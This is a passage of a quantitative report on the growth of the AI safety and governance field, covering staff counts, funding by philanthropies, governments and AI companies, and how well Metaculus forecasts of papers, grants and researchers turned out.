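McAleese's rounded totals rise from 100 non-technical FTE in 2022 to 500 in 2025, or 71% a year. The unrounded figures, 86 and 489, give 78%. Both rates are much higher than the 21% to 45% for technical staff, but a lot of the non-technical growth comes from work other than research.

None of the three government offices existed in 2022. Without those offices, or the campaigners and watchdogs, the 2025 total is 319, up from 86 in 2022, which is growth of 55% a year. If the 86 included a few campaigners, research staff grew slightly faster.

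Even 55% may be too high. Of the 319, 261 work at organisations that already existed in 2022. McAleese's total for the whole non-technical field that year was 86, so those organisations must have more than tripled unless the first survey missed some of them or used lower guesses. For example, McAleese's figure for CSET in 2022 was 10 FTE, which is disputed, and the 2025 figure was 20.

| Comparison | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth |
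|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded totals | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Unrounded totals | 86 | 489 | 78% |
| Without government offices, campaigners and watchdogs in 2025 | 86 | 319 | 55% |
| The same, if older organisations had half their present staff in 2022 | 131 | 319 | 35% |

If the older organisations already had all their present staff in 2022, growth would be only 7% a year, but that is very unlikely. GovAI, for example, had a core team of 6.5 FTE in 2018, including project managers, and McAleese gives a figure of 40 for 2025, so it grew by about 30% a year. It seems most plausible that research staff have grown by between 35% and 55% a year since 2022. At the lower end of that range, governance research grew no faster than technical research.

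McAleese's own figure for non-technical staff is about 30% a year, from a straight line fitted to the years 2010 to 2025. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so it has no constant percentage growth rate, but 30% matches the average rate needed to get from 10 people in 2010 to 500 in 2025. As with the technical staff, McAleese assumed that each organization's size was constant, so the 10 people in 2010 are DeepMind's 2025 governance staff, counted from the year it opened. If there had been one person in 2010 instead of ten, the average would be 51%. The same assumption puts 294 people in the field in 2022, more than three times the number McAleese counted at the time.

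### Regulation, compliance and advocacy

AI governance itself, as distinct from research about it, has grown quickly by several measures. The number of AI-related laws passed by American states rose from one in 2016 to 49 by 2023 and 131 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. Federal agencies introduced 25 AI-related regulations in 2023 and 59 in 2024, and the number of agencies involved rose from 21 to 42, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025). Federal policy turned towards deregulation in 2025, but Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills.

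Counts of laws have much the same weaknesses as counts of papers. For the G20 countries, Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) relies on searches of legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", followed by AI analysis and manual checks. Each law counts once, however broad it is. The same rule would give the AI Act the same weight as a state law against election deepfakes, and 15 American states introduced measures of that kind in 2024 alone.

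Far more people probably do AI governance inside companies than research it. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* from IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, found that 77% of the organisations surveyed were working on AI governance, though organisations that respond to a survey on this subject are probably more interested in it than most. IAPP's *The time to professionalize AI governance is now* proposes filling the new AI governance jobs with people from privacy, cybersecurity, risk management and compliance. These people decide how a bank or an insurer may use AI, and few of them publish research.

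"AI governance" is now common enough in job titles to appear in salary surveys. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) gave figures for AI governance professionals for the first time. The recruitment firm Barclay Simpson (2026) cites a study by a Cisco-led industry group, which found that AI risk and governance specialist was the fastest-growing of the 50 IT jobs it examined. In Barclay Simpson's own survey, 57% of AI governance professionals worked for consultancies. A count of job advertisements with "AI governance" in the title would therefore mostly measure demand for compliance staff.

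Advocacy is much smaller, but it has grown too. More than half of the 79 FTE in McAleese's advocacy category are at organisations that began advocacy in 2023 or later. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, has 20 FTE. These figures leave out political spending, which can grow without adding many staff.

Of the 489 non-technical FTE, 195 work at organisations new since 2023. The three government offices, advocacy and watchdog work account for 137 of these, and research and other governance work account for the other 58. The research organisations are mostly older, and much of their growth came from hiring.

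### How much each drove the others after 2022

Debelak and colleagues argue that regulation stimulated research, because publications rose sharply as the EU developed the AI Act. The timing is consistent with this, as only 15 of their 209 papers appeared before 2021, when the Act was proposed. Most of this literature therefore could not have influenced the original draft. Regulation in one place also seems to prompt research elsewhere. The United States contributed to 49 papers, more than any other country, even though the search favoured European institutions.

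But the search selects papers that mention European or international institutions, so we should expect its results to follow European policy. The timing also fits another cause, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Output hardly changed between 2021 and 2022, after the proposal, and grew rapidly only after ChatGPT's release. In Kim and colleagues' keyword analysis, "ChatGPT" was one of the three central terms, along with "education" and "ethics".

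One way to separate the effect of the AI Act from general interest in AI after ChatGPT is to look at papers that have no necessary connection with law. From 2023 to 2024, the number of documents that Azmi and colleagues found in Scopus with "AI safety" or "safe AI" rose from 86 to 198, a factor of 2.3. The number of governance papers that Debelak and colleagues found in Scopus rose from 16 to 75, a factor of 4.7. If general interest affected both groups equally, it would account for a factor of 2.3, and the remaining factor of about two would be specific to governance. The AI Act may explain much of that remainder, but the search terms may too, since more authors could cite the Act once it was law. The starting number of 16 is also very small. In Web of Science, governance papers rose by a factor of only 1.7 that year, less than the AI safety documents in Scopus, so by this comparison there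 is no extra growth to attribute to the Act.

Regulation had a more direct effect on the number of staff. Governments created the three offices that account for 85 full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff, about a fifth of the rise from 86 to 489. New rules also give companies a reason to hire compliance staff, though many would have wanted some control over employees' use of chatbots even without the rules.

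The influence of research or advocacy on regulation is harder to trace than the reverse. Researchers often advise officials in private or take government jobs, and neither appears in a publication index. Citations in draft laws and impact assessments would give some evidence, as would the career histories of the people who wrote those documents. Growth figures can't show which influenced which, because research, advocacy and regulation all expanded within about two years of ChatGPT's release.

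## Measuring the money

Funding figures show faster recent growth than counts of papers or staff. They are easy to misread, however, because the same dollar can appear as a pledge in one year, a grant in the next and a salary the year after.

### Four quantities that people call funding

It helps to keep four quantities apart:

- pledges, which are promises to give money in future
- grants awarded, which a funder has approved for a particular recipient
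- money spent, which recipients have paid out for salaries, computing and other costs
- research bought at constant cost, which is spending divided by the current price of a fixed amount of research, such as one researcher's work for a year

Pledges, grants and payments can differ widely, as the OpenAI Foundation's figures show. The foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, planned to invest more than $1 billion within a year, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that funds safety projects. By late September 2026 the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. These sums cover all its programmes, including medical research. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million for AI resilience, its programme closest to AI safety, but by November it had not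 published a list of those grants.

Pledges can overstate or understate what a funder later gives. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that money seems never to have materialised. In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million in a call for proposals covering 21 areas of technical safety research, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site. The call helped raise the funder's technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

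The grants awarded in a year often exceed the money spent that year because large grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together, the two grants add about $138 million to the year's awards but fund only about $58 million of spending a year.

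Even money spent is a poor guide to the amount of research, as Farquhar warned in 2017, because researchers' costs differ so much:

spending = number of researchers × cost per researcher

Suppose a charity pays a researcher $150,000. An employer's total cost, including taxes, offices and computing, is often about twice the salary, so the charity spends $300,000. An AI company then hires the same person for $1.5 million, which is plausible, since Coefficient Giving says safety staff at the big companies can earn millions of dollars a year. With the same allowance for other costs, the company spends $3 million, so measured spending on the same researcher has risen tenfold.

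In a small field, a few researchers moving to companies can distort total spending. If 100 researchers cost $300,000 each, the total is $30 million. If ten of them move to companies where they cost $3 million each, the total rises to $57 million.

Adjusting for consumer prices would not remove this effect, because pay for AI researchers has risen much faster than those prices. A proper adjustment needs the average cost of a safety researcher in each year, and nobody has published that series. Coefficient Giving says it often encourages its grantees to plan for more computing and higher salaries, so some of its extra money will raise the cost per researcher. But larger grants do not always raise that cost. Epoch AI's new grant is worth at least 2.7 times as much per year as its previous support from Coefficient Giving, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity.

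### A yearly series from 2018 to 2026

No one has published a consistent funding series for the whole period, so the table below combines figures with different scopes. Apart from Open Philanthropy, the main early funders were the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants until it closed in August 2026. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs its own funds.

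| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about $31 million | Open Philanthropy's AI grants, read from a trend line |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Effective altruist donors worldwide |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | One estimate of all spending on reducing AI risk |
| 2021 | about $59 million | Open Philanthropy's AI grants, read from the same trend line |
| 2022 | about $32 million | FTX Future Fund only, February to August |
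| 2023 | about $80 million | AI safety grants by Open Philanthropy, SFF and LTFF |
| 2024 | about $240 million | Coefficient Giving, SFF, Longview and LTFF |
| 2025 | about $570 million | Eight funders |
| 2026 | about $1.85 billion | Thirteen funders, mostly expected amounts |

The values for 2018 and 2021 come from *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis that fitted a straight line to the funder's yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by $9.3 million a year in 2020 dollars. Its value for 2018, the middle year, equals the average for the period, about $31 million. The actual total for any one year could be far from the line, which accounts for only 42% of the variation. Open Philanthropy often awarded several years of support at once. In 2021, for example, it awarded the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million over five years.

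The 2019 estimate, made by 80,000 Hours, covers donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The $40 million is less than the $55 million Open Philanthropy recommended for CSET that January, so the estimate must either leave out that grant or spread it over several years. The range for 2020 comes from the philosopher Toby Ord.

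The FTX Future Fund, a large funder that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started in February 2022 and had awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. The fund ended when FTX went bankrupt in November, and the bankruptcy process forced many recipients of later grants to return the money. Some of the $32 million may also never have reached its recipients.

Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* explains that Open Philanthropy opened a programme for Future Fund grantees who had lost their support. Although its available assets lost almost half their value in 2022, Open Philanthropy raised its grants for all causes from roughly $400 million to over $650 million. Berger does not give a separate total for AI, so the table cannot show whether Open Philanthropy made up for the loss of FTX funding.

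Open Philanthropy's database lists about $46 million for AI safety in 2023. SFF gave about $30 million that year and LTFF about $4 million. The 2024 figure for Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also $46 million, but it covers only technical research. The funder's wider total for 2024, which includes security and field building, is $168 million. Comparing that total with the 2023 figure would suggest that its giving nearly quadrupled in a year, but part of the difference comes from scope.

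Coefficient Giving's figures for its own commitments have had a stable scope since 2024. It committed $168 million in 2024 and about twice that, $351 million, in 2025. In September 2026 it said it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, which would nearly triple the 2025 total. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

Extrapolating the straight line fitted in 2022 gave $105 million of AI grants for 2025. The grants database now shows $324 million for the corresponding fund, about three times as much.

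The totals for 2025 and 2026 are sums of the amounts in Manifund's bulletin. They count some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, the course provider, and BlueDot makes grants with the money. Several of the 2026 figures are uncertain. Longview has removed the page with its $200 million target, and the $40 million figure for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is an estimate. SFF's $64 million figure is more reliable because the fund has published its main recommendations for the year.

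The series grew by about 19% a year from 2019 to 2023, then sevenfold from 2023 to 2025. Meanwhile, the technical staff on McAleese's lists grew by roughly 21% to 45% a year. The wider range of funders accounts for some of this difference, but the money has clearly grown faster than the number of people.

Dividing the money by the number of staff gives a rough check. About 850 of the people on McAleese's 2025 lists worked outside the big AI companies and government offices. If the $570 million had paid for them alone, each would have cost about $670,000, more than twice as much as the charity researcher in the example above. But some grants paid for work in later years, and others for courses, events or computing. McAleese's lists also miss many researchers, especially in universities.

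### Why the grants database falls short

Coefficient Giving's public database is an incomplete source for a yearly series. For 2025 it lists 189 grants worth $324 million in the main AI fund, less than the $351 million that the funder says it committed. Manifund reaches $409 million by adding $85 million listed under another fund, for global catastrophic risks in general, so its total may include some work on other risks.

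The gap is much wider for 2026. By mid-October the database listed $241 million for the main AI fund. It omitted three grants that together are worth about as much: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation; the grant of more than $70 million for Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Publication delays are one reason the database can understate recent spending. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, a compilation of grants by effective altruist funders, relied on the database until a reader pointed out that it might omit as much as half of the 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Its author then added grants that the funder had not yet published or never would. This made the recent totals more complete but no longer comparable with those of earlier years.

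The database also generally omits money that other donors give on Coefficient Giving's advice. Open Philanthropy warned in its report on 2024 that the omission made the database an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work. In 2024, about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2025, other donors supplied over $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes.

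Manifund has built a larger database, Trace, which tracks $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders. It is useful for finding out who supports a given organisation, but less suited to measuring growth, because Manifund uses AI to assign most of the subject tags and guesses the totals of funders that do not report their grants.

### Government money

Governments were small funders of Narrow AI safety research in 2018, but one government pledge can now exceed a year of charitable grants. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute, more than the three charitable funders in the table awarded that year. However, the pledge had no yearly breakdown, and the taskforce's work included policy and international coordination as well as research.

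The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of this, so adding the whole programme to its grants would count that money twice. A newer American programme, AI Forge, gives university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project raises a similar problem on a larger scale. It has over £27 million for outside researchers, from backers that include charities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The project does not publish how much each backer contributed, so outsiders can't divide the total between government, charity and industry.

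Spending on university research is even harder to estimate. In 2022 Britain's main public research funder announced £117 million for doctoral training centres in AI, but responsible and trustworthy AI was only one of several priorities. The amount counted might range from almost none of that money under a Narrow count to a large part of it under a Broad one. One estimate, based on a set of assumptions, put 2023 funding for academic safety research from sources other than effective altruist funders at between $220,000 and $64 million.

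For these reasons, the table leaves out government money. A government institute's full budget would overstate its research spending anyway, because such offices also advise ministers, negotiate with companies and, in the European AI Office's case, help enforce the law.

### What the AI companies spend

The leading companies do not publish comparable safety budgets, so outsiders multiply an estimated number of safety staff by an estimated cost per person. For 2023, this method gave a combined total of about $32 million for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate assumed a total cost of $300,000 to $600,000 per person.

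Newer estimates vary far more because both inputs are uncertain:

| Staff | Cost per person | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 85 (McAleese, three companies, 2025) | $600,000 | $51 million |
| 373 (Olson, four companies, 2026) | $600,000 | $224 million |
| 373 (Olson, four companies, 2026) | $3 million | $1.1 billion |

The highest estimate is 22 times the lowest, although both count safety staff at nearly the same companies. The lowest is probably too low, because McAleese's company figures seem to be undercounts. The highest assumes that everyone in a safety role costs as much as the expensive researcher in the earlier example, which is unlikely for policy or moderation staff. But a company may spend much more on computing than a non-profit does, so doubling the salary may not be enough.

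Deciding which work to count is also hard. OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Many people regard it as a safety technique, but it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. An accountant could reasonably assign its cost to safety or to product development, or split it between them.

Companies also support outside researchers. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced a fund of over $10 million, most of which it distributed in 2024 and 2025. Other companies give computing power instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for its own training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Nvidia has promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. A company may value such gifts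 at the price it charges customers, which can be well above its own cost of providing them.

### What the grants pay for

Much of the money for AI safety does not pay directly for research. In 2024 technical research received $46 million of Coefficient Giving's $168 million, or 27%. Most of the rest went to security and field building, such as training programmes. In 2025 the total was larger, and technical research received 45% of it.

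According to one analysis, about 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical research grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. If that percentage applies to the full $46 million, it comes to about $31 million. This is reasonably consistent with Open Philanthropy's own report, which lists roughly $25 million for benchmarks of AI agents alone.

One reason for this emphasis was that governments and companies needed tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or create pandemics, and some of them soon used the new benchmarks. But the percentage covers only one funder in one year, and a few large grants could change the balance. The $160 million for alignment research at Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads, is more than three times the funder's total technical giving in 2024.

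The larger budget has also changed how Coefficient Giving works. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and the funder approved the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Faster approval gets money to researchers sooner but leaves less time to evaluate proposals. Of all the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for global catastrophic risks, more than half date from 2026. It expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be large enough to use the new donors' money well.

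### How few funders there are

In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in Manifund's table. If the expected amounts for 2026 are right, its share will fall to 54%, even though its giving will more than double.

A common measure of concentration is the effective number of funders:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here each s is one funder's fraction of the total. With four equal funders, the effective number would be 4. For the eight funders of 2025 it is only 1.8, because one of them accounts for so much of the total. For the thirteen funders of 2026 it is 3.0.

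Even the 2026 figure overstates the funders' independence from one another. Moskovitz, the main funder of Coefficient Giving, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. He and Tallinn both back Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that expected to award about $45 million in its first round. Lists of funders long named LTFF separately, though about 40% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

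Coefficient Giving itself sees this as a problem. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that other donors could correct the organization's blind spots. Coefficient Giving admits there that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive. Many of its leading grantees want less than half of their income to come from a single source. Policy groups have a particular reason to want varied donors, because a conservative group gains credibility from conservative donors and a European group from European ones.

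Philanthropists gave about $9–15 billion to climate work in 2023, which the same article estimates was around 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That ratio implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, two or three times the total in the table. Coefficient Giving must have used a wider definition or counted donors who are missing from the table. It was also trying to recruit donors, so it had an interest in finding a large gap.

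Acknowledgements in published papers give an independent measure of how concentrated funding is. Of the safety papers in the conference tracker, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, 10 credit LTFF and 8 credit the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 are about 5% of the papers whose full text the tracker could retrieve. The search may have missed some credits, but the result suggests conference research depends on Open Philanthropy much less than the specialised non-profits do.

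The donors also share a financial risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the value or revenue of the leading AI companies fell by 80% within two years. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like donors who work at those companies, have much of their wealth tied to AI. A crash could therefore reduce several sources of funding at once, as the fall in asset prices and the failure of FTX did in 2022. One commenter on Chen's questions thought the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI progress had slowed.

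### Money that is not research funding

Political spending by people concerned about AI safety has grown large enough to distort an estimate of research funding that includes it. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on American races in the 2026 election cycle, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's technical research grants in all of 2024. The money supports candidates who favour regulation. It may affect how safely companies develop AI, but it does not fund research.

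Much of this spending is a response to opponents. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the main political committee against AI regulation started with more than $100 million. If that committee spent more, safety donors might do the same, and a total that included elections would rise even if the amount of research stayed the same.

Spending on public communication also belongs in a separate category. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, describes a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the safety movement that is paying for coverage of AI. Such money should not count as research funding, though it might count as field building if its purpose were to attract researchers.

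Investments in companies should be counted separately from grants. Coefficient Giving expects to back several for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity, and by default it will donate its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation. The investment may pay for safety work, but adding the value of the shares to safety grants would count money that was never meant for AI safety.

The largest sums have been pledged but not yet given. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Before any of this pays for safety research, the founders have to transfer or sell shares, choose AI safety over other causes and make grants, and the recipients have to hire people. The shares may also lose value before then. After the 80% fall that Chen considers, $1 billion of pledged shares would be worth $200 million.

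Projections of new giving by people who have become rich from AI are even less certain. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports an estimate by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that this wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The estimate depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and only Anthropic has done so. The estimate also covers every cause from medicine to the arts. If 2.5% of the money went to AI safety, that would be $1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

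## What practitioners forecast, and how the forecasts did

Berger's estimate of $40 billion a year will be hard to check, because nobody sorts donations by whether the donor got rich from AI. A testable forecast needs a number, a date, and a measure that stays the same until that date. People who fund or do AI safety research have published very few such forecasts of the field's size.

The hardest part of writing a forecasting question is choosing how to measure the outcome. Open Philanthropy once commissioned a long list of forecasting questions about AI, and the researchers who compiled it thought that some would take an unreasonable effort to resolve. They worded many questions to rely on a "resolution council", a panel that would give its best estimate when the date came. A panel makes more questions answerable, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgement too.

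### Scoring a forecast

A simple score for a numerical forecast is the logarithm of the outcome divided by the forecast:

error = ln(actual / forecast)

An error of zero means the forecast was exactly right. The error is +0.69 if the outcome is twice the forecast and −0.69 if it is half. The percentage errors would be 100% and 50%, although both forecasts were wrong by a factor of two. Small errors are close to percentages, so +0.10 means the outcome was about 10% above the forecast.

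Some forecasts also include a range. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, shows the middle half of the combined forecast. Even when the forecasts are good, about half of all outcomes should fall outside this range.

### Papers on AI safety

In *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published*, Metaculus asked its users to predict the number of such papers on arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post preprints. The question was part of *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a Metaculus tournament with $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus has asked it about several periods, three of which have results.

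| Period | Forecasters | Forecast (middle half) | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 – June 2021 | 84 | 287 | 260 | −0.10 |
| January 2021 – January 2022 | 39 | 583 (497–689) | 560 | −0.04 |
| February 2021 – February 2023 | 31 | 1,464 (1,184–1,763) | 1,211 | −0.19 |

All three forecasts were slightly too high. The two-year result was only just inside the middle half.

The three tests are not independent, because their periods overlap. Papers from the spring of 2021 count towards all three results. The forecasters also had some help, since Metaculus accepted answers to the one-year and two-year questions until two months after each period had begun.

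Most of the two-year error came from overestimating growth. Subtracting the one-year result from the two-year result gives about 650 papers for the second year, 16% more than in the first. Subtracting the forecasts the same way gives about 880, 51% more than the first-year forecast. These estimates are rough because the periods start a month apart and different people answered the two questions.

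Forecasters made similar overestimates outside safety. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the tournament. Forecasters overestimated the number of papers across several subfields of machine learning, as well as growth in computing power. Prieto warned that counts over periods as short as six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on underlying growth.

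Paper counts are still among the easier things to forecast. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, looked at 16 numerical questions about AI and found that only two outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, when about eight should have. Both were paper counts, and both were slightly below the forecast. Dillon suggested that extending the existing trend is usually enough for such questions. Metaculus (2019) forecast 27,400 AI papers of every kind on arXiv that year, and the result was 27,050, but the question closed after ten months of the year had passed.

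### The forecast due at the end of 2026

A longer version of the question covers 2021 through 2026. It was still unresolved in June 2026 and is due to resolve on 31 December 2026. Metaculus's final forecast is 7,121 papers, with an interquartile range of 4,841 to 10,060.

If the earlier results of 560 papers in 2021 and 650 in 2022 are right, output must have grown by about 36% a year since then to reach the forecast of 7,121. Growth of about 14% a year would give the lower end of the forecast's range, and about 56% the upper end.

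The outcome therefore depends heavily on which papers the search finds. If their number grew 33% a year, as in ETO's broad count, the total would be about 6,800, very close to the forecast. If it doubled every year, as the narrow conference counts roughly did, the total would be about 20,700. The search is unlike either count. It found 560 papers for 2021, while the conference tracker had 31 and ETO's database had about 7,700, assuming ETO's output grew smoothly.

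Changes in vocabulary could also affect the result. "Explainability" was a common word for this kind of research in 2020, but by 2025 most of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found were about attacking or constraining models. A paper on jailbreaks may not contain any of the words in the question's title. Whoever resolves the question must use the original search terms for the score to be meaningful, but those terms may miss much of the newer research.

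The question stayed open until February 2025, when four of its six years were over and the papers from those years could be counted. Few forecasters seem to have counted them, since the forecast's upper quartile was still twice its lower quartile. The forecast had also hardly changed since October 2024, when MetaculusOutlooks, the account that posted the question, showed it at 6,972.

The Metaculus forecast of 14,500 papers for the ten years to February 2031 fits poorly with the six-year forecast of 7,121. The difference leaves about 7,400 papers for the four years after 2026, or about 1,800 a year. But if output grew steadily to reach the six-year total, about 2,200 papers would appear in 2026 alone. The two forecasts therefore imply that annual output will fall, which is probably not what most of the forecasters believed. Medians from different groups of people need not add up exactly,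 but this is a large gap for a growing field.

### Money

In a 2017 post for AI Impacts, Farquhar forecast that spending on AI safety would reach $10.5 million that year, 60% more than in 2016. Based on a later figure of $9 million, the error would be −0.15. However, that figure is cited to the same post, so it may be a version of the forecast rather than a measurement of actual spending.

Farquhar called the 2017 numbers "a very loose guess". He had not asked the research centres how fast they could grow, and he left out Bengio's new centre and the next round of grants from the Future of Life Institute. To score the forecast properly, someone would have to add up actual spending in 2017 with the same exclusions.

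Forecasts of Open Philanthropy's grants are easier to check. In *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area*, tetraspace (2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the funder's AI grants for 2021. The forecast was $50.3 million and the result was $64.1 million, an error of +0.24, which is respectable for such an irregular series. The grants had been $63 million in 2019 and $15 million in 2020, so repeating the 2020 figure would have given an error of +1.45, and averaging the two years would have given about +0.50.

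The forecast for 2025 was far less accurate. Metaculus' *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction* (2021) closed on 31 May 2025 with a forecast of $75.5 million and an interquartile range of $46 million to $119 million. The size of the error depends on which published total is used as the outcome.

| Measure of the funder's AI giving in 2025 | Amount | Error |
|---|---|---|
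| Technical safety research only | $157 million | +0.73 |
| Main AI fund in the public grants database | $324 million | +1.46 |
| Coefficient Giving's total for technical safety, security and field building | $351 million | +1.54 |
| Manifund's total, which adds a second fund | $409 million | +1.69 |

The forecast was too low on any reasonable definition. The size of the error depends heavily on the measure, but even the smallest amount is well above the middle half of the forecast range.

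The forecast rose only slightly, from $64 million in 2021, when only ten people had answered, to $75.5 million in May 2025. The 2021 forecast gave a 10% chance of more than $220 million. The funder committed $168 million in 2024, so the May 2025 forecast implied a sharp fall. Some forecasters had probably not updated their answers from years earlier, and slow publication of grants may have misled others.

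Dillon, who posts on Metaculus as Charles (2021), also asked about the funder's giving to all causes in 2025. The last forecast was $587 million, but Berger (2026) reports that the funder directed over $1 billion. The error was at least +0.53, or about +0.31 without the $200 million or so that came from donors other than Good Ventures. In 2021, forecasters gave a 20% chance to a total above $1 billion, so the result was not far outside what they expected.

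Forecasters expected about 13% of the funder's giving to go to AI, and the actual share was about 35%. Underestimating that share accounted for about two thirds of the error in the AI funding forecast, and underestimating the funder's total giving accounted for about a third.

The forecast for 2030 may go wrong in the same way. In November 2025 the median was $142 million, with an interquartile range of $64 million to $395 million. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, so its AI giving would have to fall by about 86% for the median to be right. A market crash or a change of strategy could cause that, but neither seems likely enough to be the central forecast. In 2021 the median forecast for 2030 was even lower, at $39 million, and forecasters saw a 23% chance that the funder would give less than $10 million to AI.

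Funders can misjudge their own giving over a much shorter period. According to an earlier version of Manifund's bulletin, SFF planned to give $20–40 million in 2026. It recommended $63 million in its main round, an error of +0.74 from the midpoint of that range. Without Moskovitz's $29 million, the total would have been $34 million, which is within the range, so SFF seems to have predicted its usual resources well but not anticipated another large donor.

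### Researchers and organisations

McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, contains the most detailed staffing forecasts. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical researchers and extended it at 28% a year. The curve reaches about 484 FTE in 2025 and passes 1,000 in 2028. McAleese gave no range, and the post's conclusion gives 2030 instead as the date for 1,000 researchers.

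McAleese's 2025 survey counted 604 technical FTE, an error of +0.22. The uncorrected total of 620 would make it +0.25.

Most of this error was already there in 2022. The curve grows 28% a year and reaches 484 in 2025, which puts it at only 231 in 2022, when McAleese's own survey counted 277. The data behind the curve add up to 237 and still include the old figures for several organisations that McAleese revised elsewhere in the post after readers' comments. They also include 50 people from the Alignment Forum, whereas the final survey counted 80 people outside the listed organisations. McAleese seems to have corrected the survey without refitting the curve. The low starting point accounts for +0.18 of the error, and growth of 30% a year rather than the curve's 28% accounts for +0.04.

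The close match in growth rates is partly luck, because the 2025 list was more complete. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a reader suggested further organisations, and McAleese replied that they had never come up in the search. The table shows how much the error depends on who counts.

| Who counts in 2025 | Technical FTE | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the 2025 list | 604 | +0.22 |
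| Without the 20 organisations that the 2022 survey had missed | 461 | −0.05 |
| The same, plus 80 people outside the listed organisations, as in 2022 | 541 | +0.11 |
| Rough total if the 2025 list is as incomplete as the 2022 one | 990 | +0.72 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparisons because they come closest to the 2022 definition. They suggest the forecast was accurate to within about 11%, but they do not show whether it was too high or too low. The last row is a better guess at the field's real size, but McAleese was not trying to forecast that.

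The forecast for the number of organisations looks much worse. McAleese estimated that the number was growing by 14% a year and would rise from 20 to 40 by 2029. That rate implies about 30 in 2025, but the 2025 list has 67, an error of +0.80, and already exceeds the forecast for 2029.

A more thorough search in 2025 could explain some or nearly all of this error. Removing the 20 older organisations that the 2022 survey missed leaves 47 and reduces the error to +0.45. But a search like the one in 2022 would also have missed some of the 30 organisations founded since. The 2022 survey found 17 of the 37 older organisations on the 2025 list, or 46%. If a similar search had found the same percentage of the new ones, the total would be 31, almost exactly as forecast. The comparable total is probably between 31 and 47, because the 2022 survey was good at finding new organisations and listed six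 founded that year.

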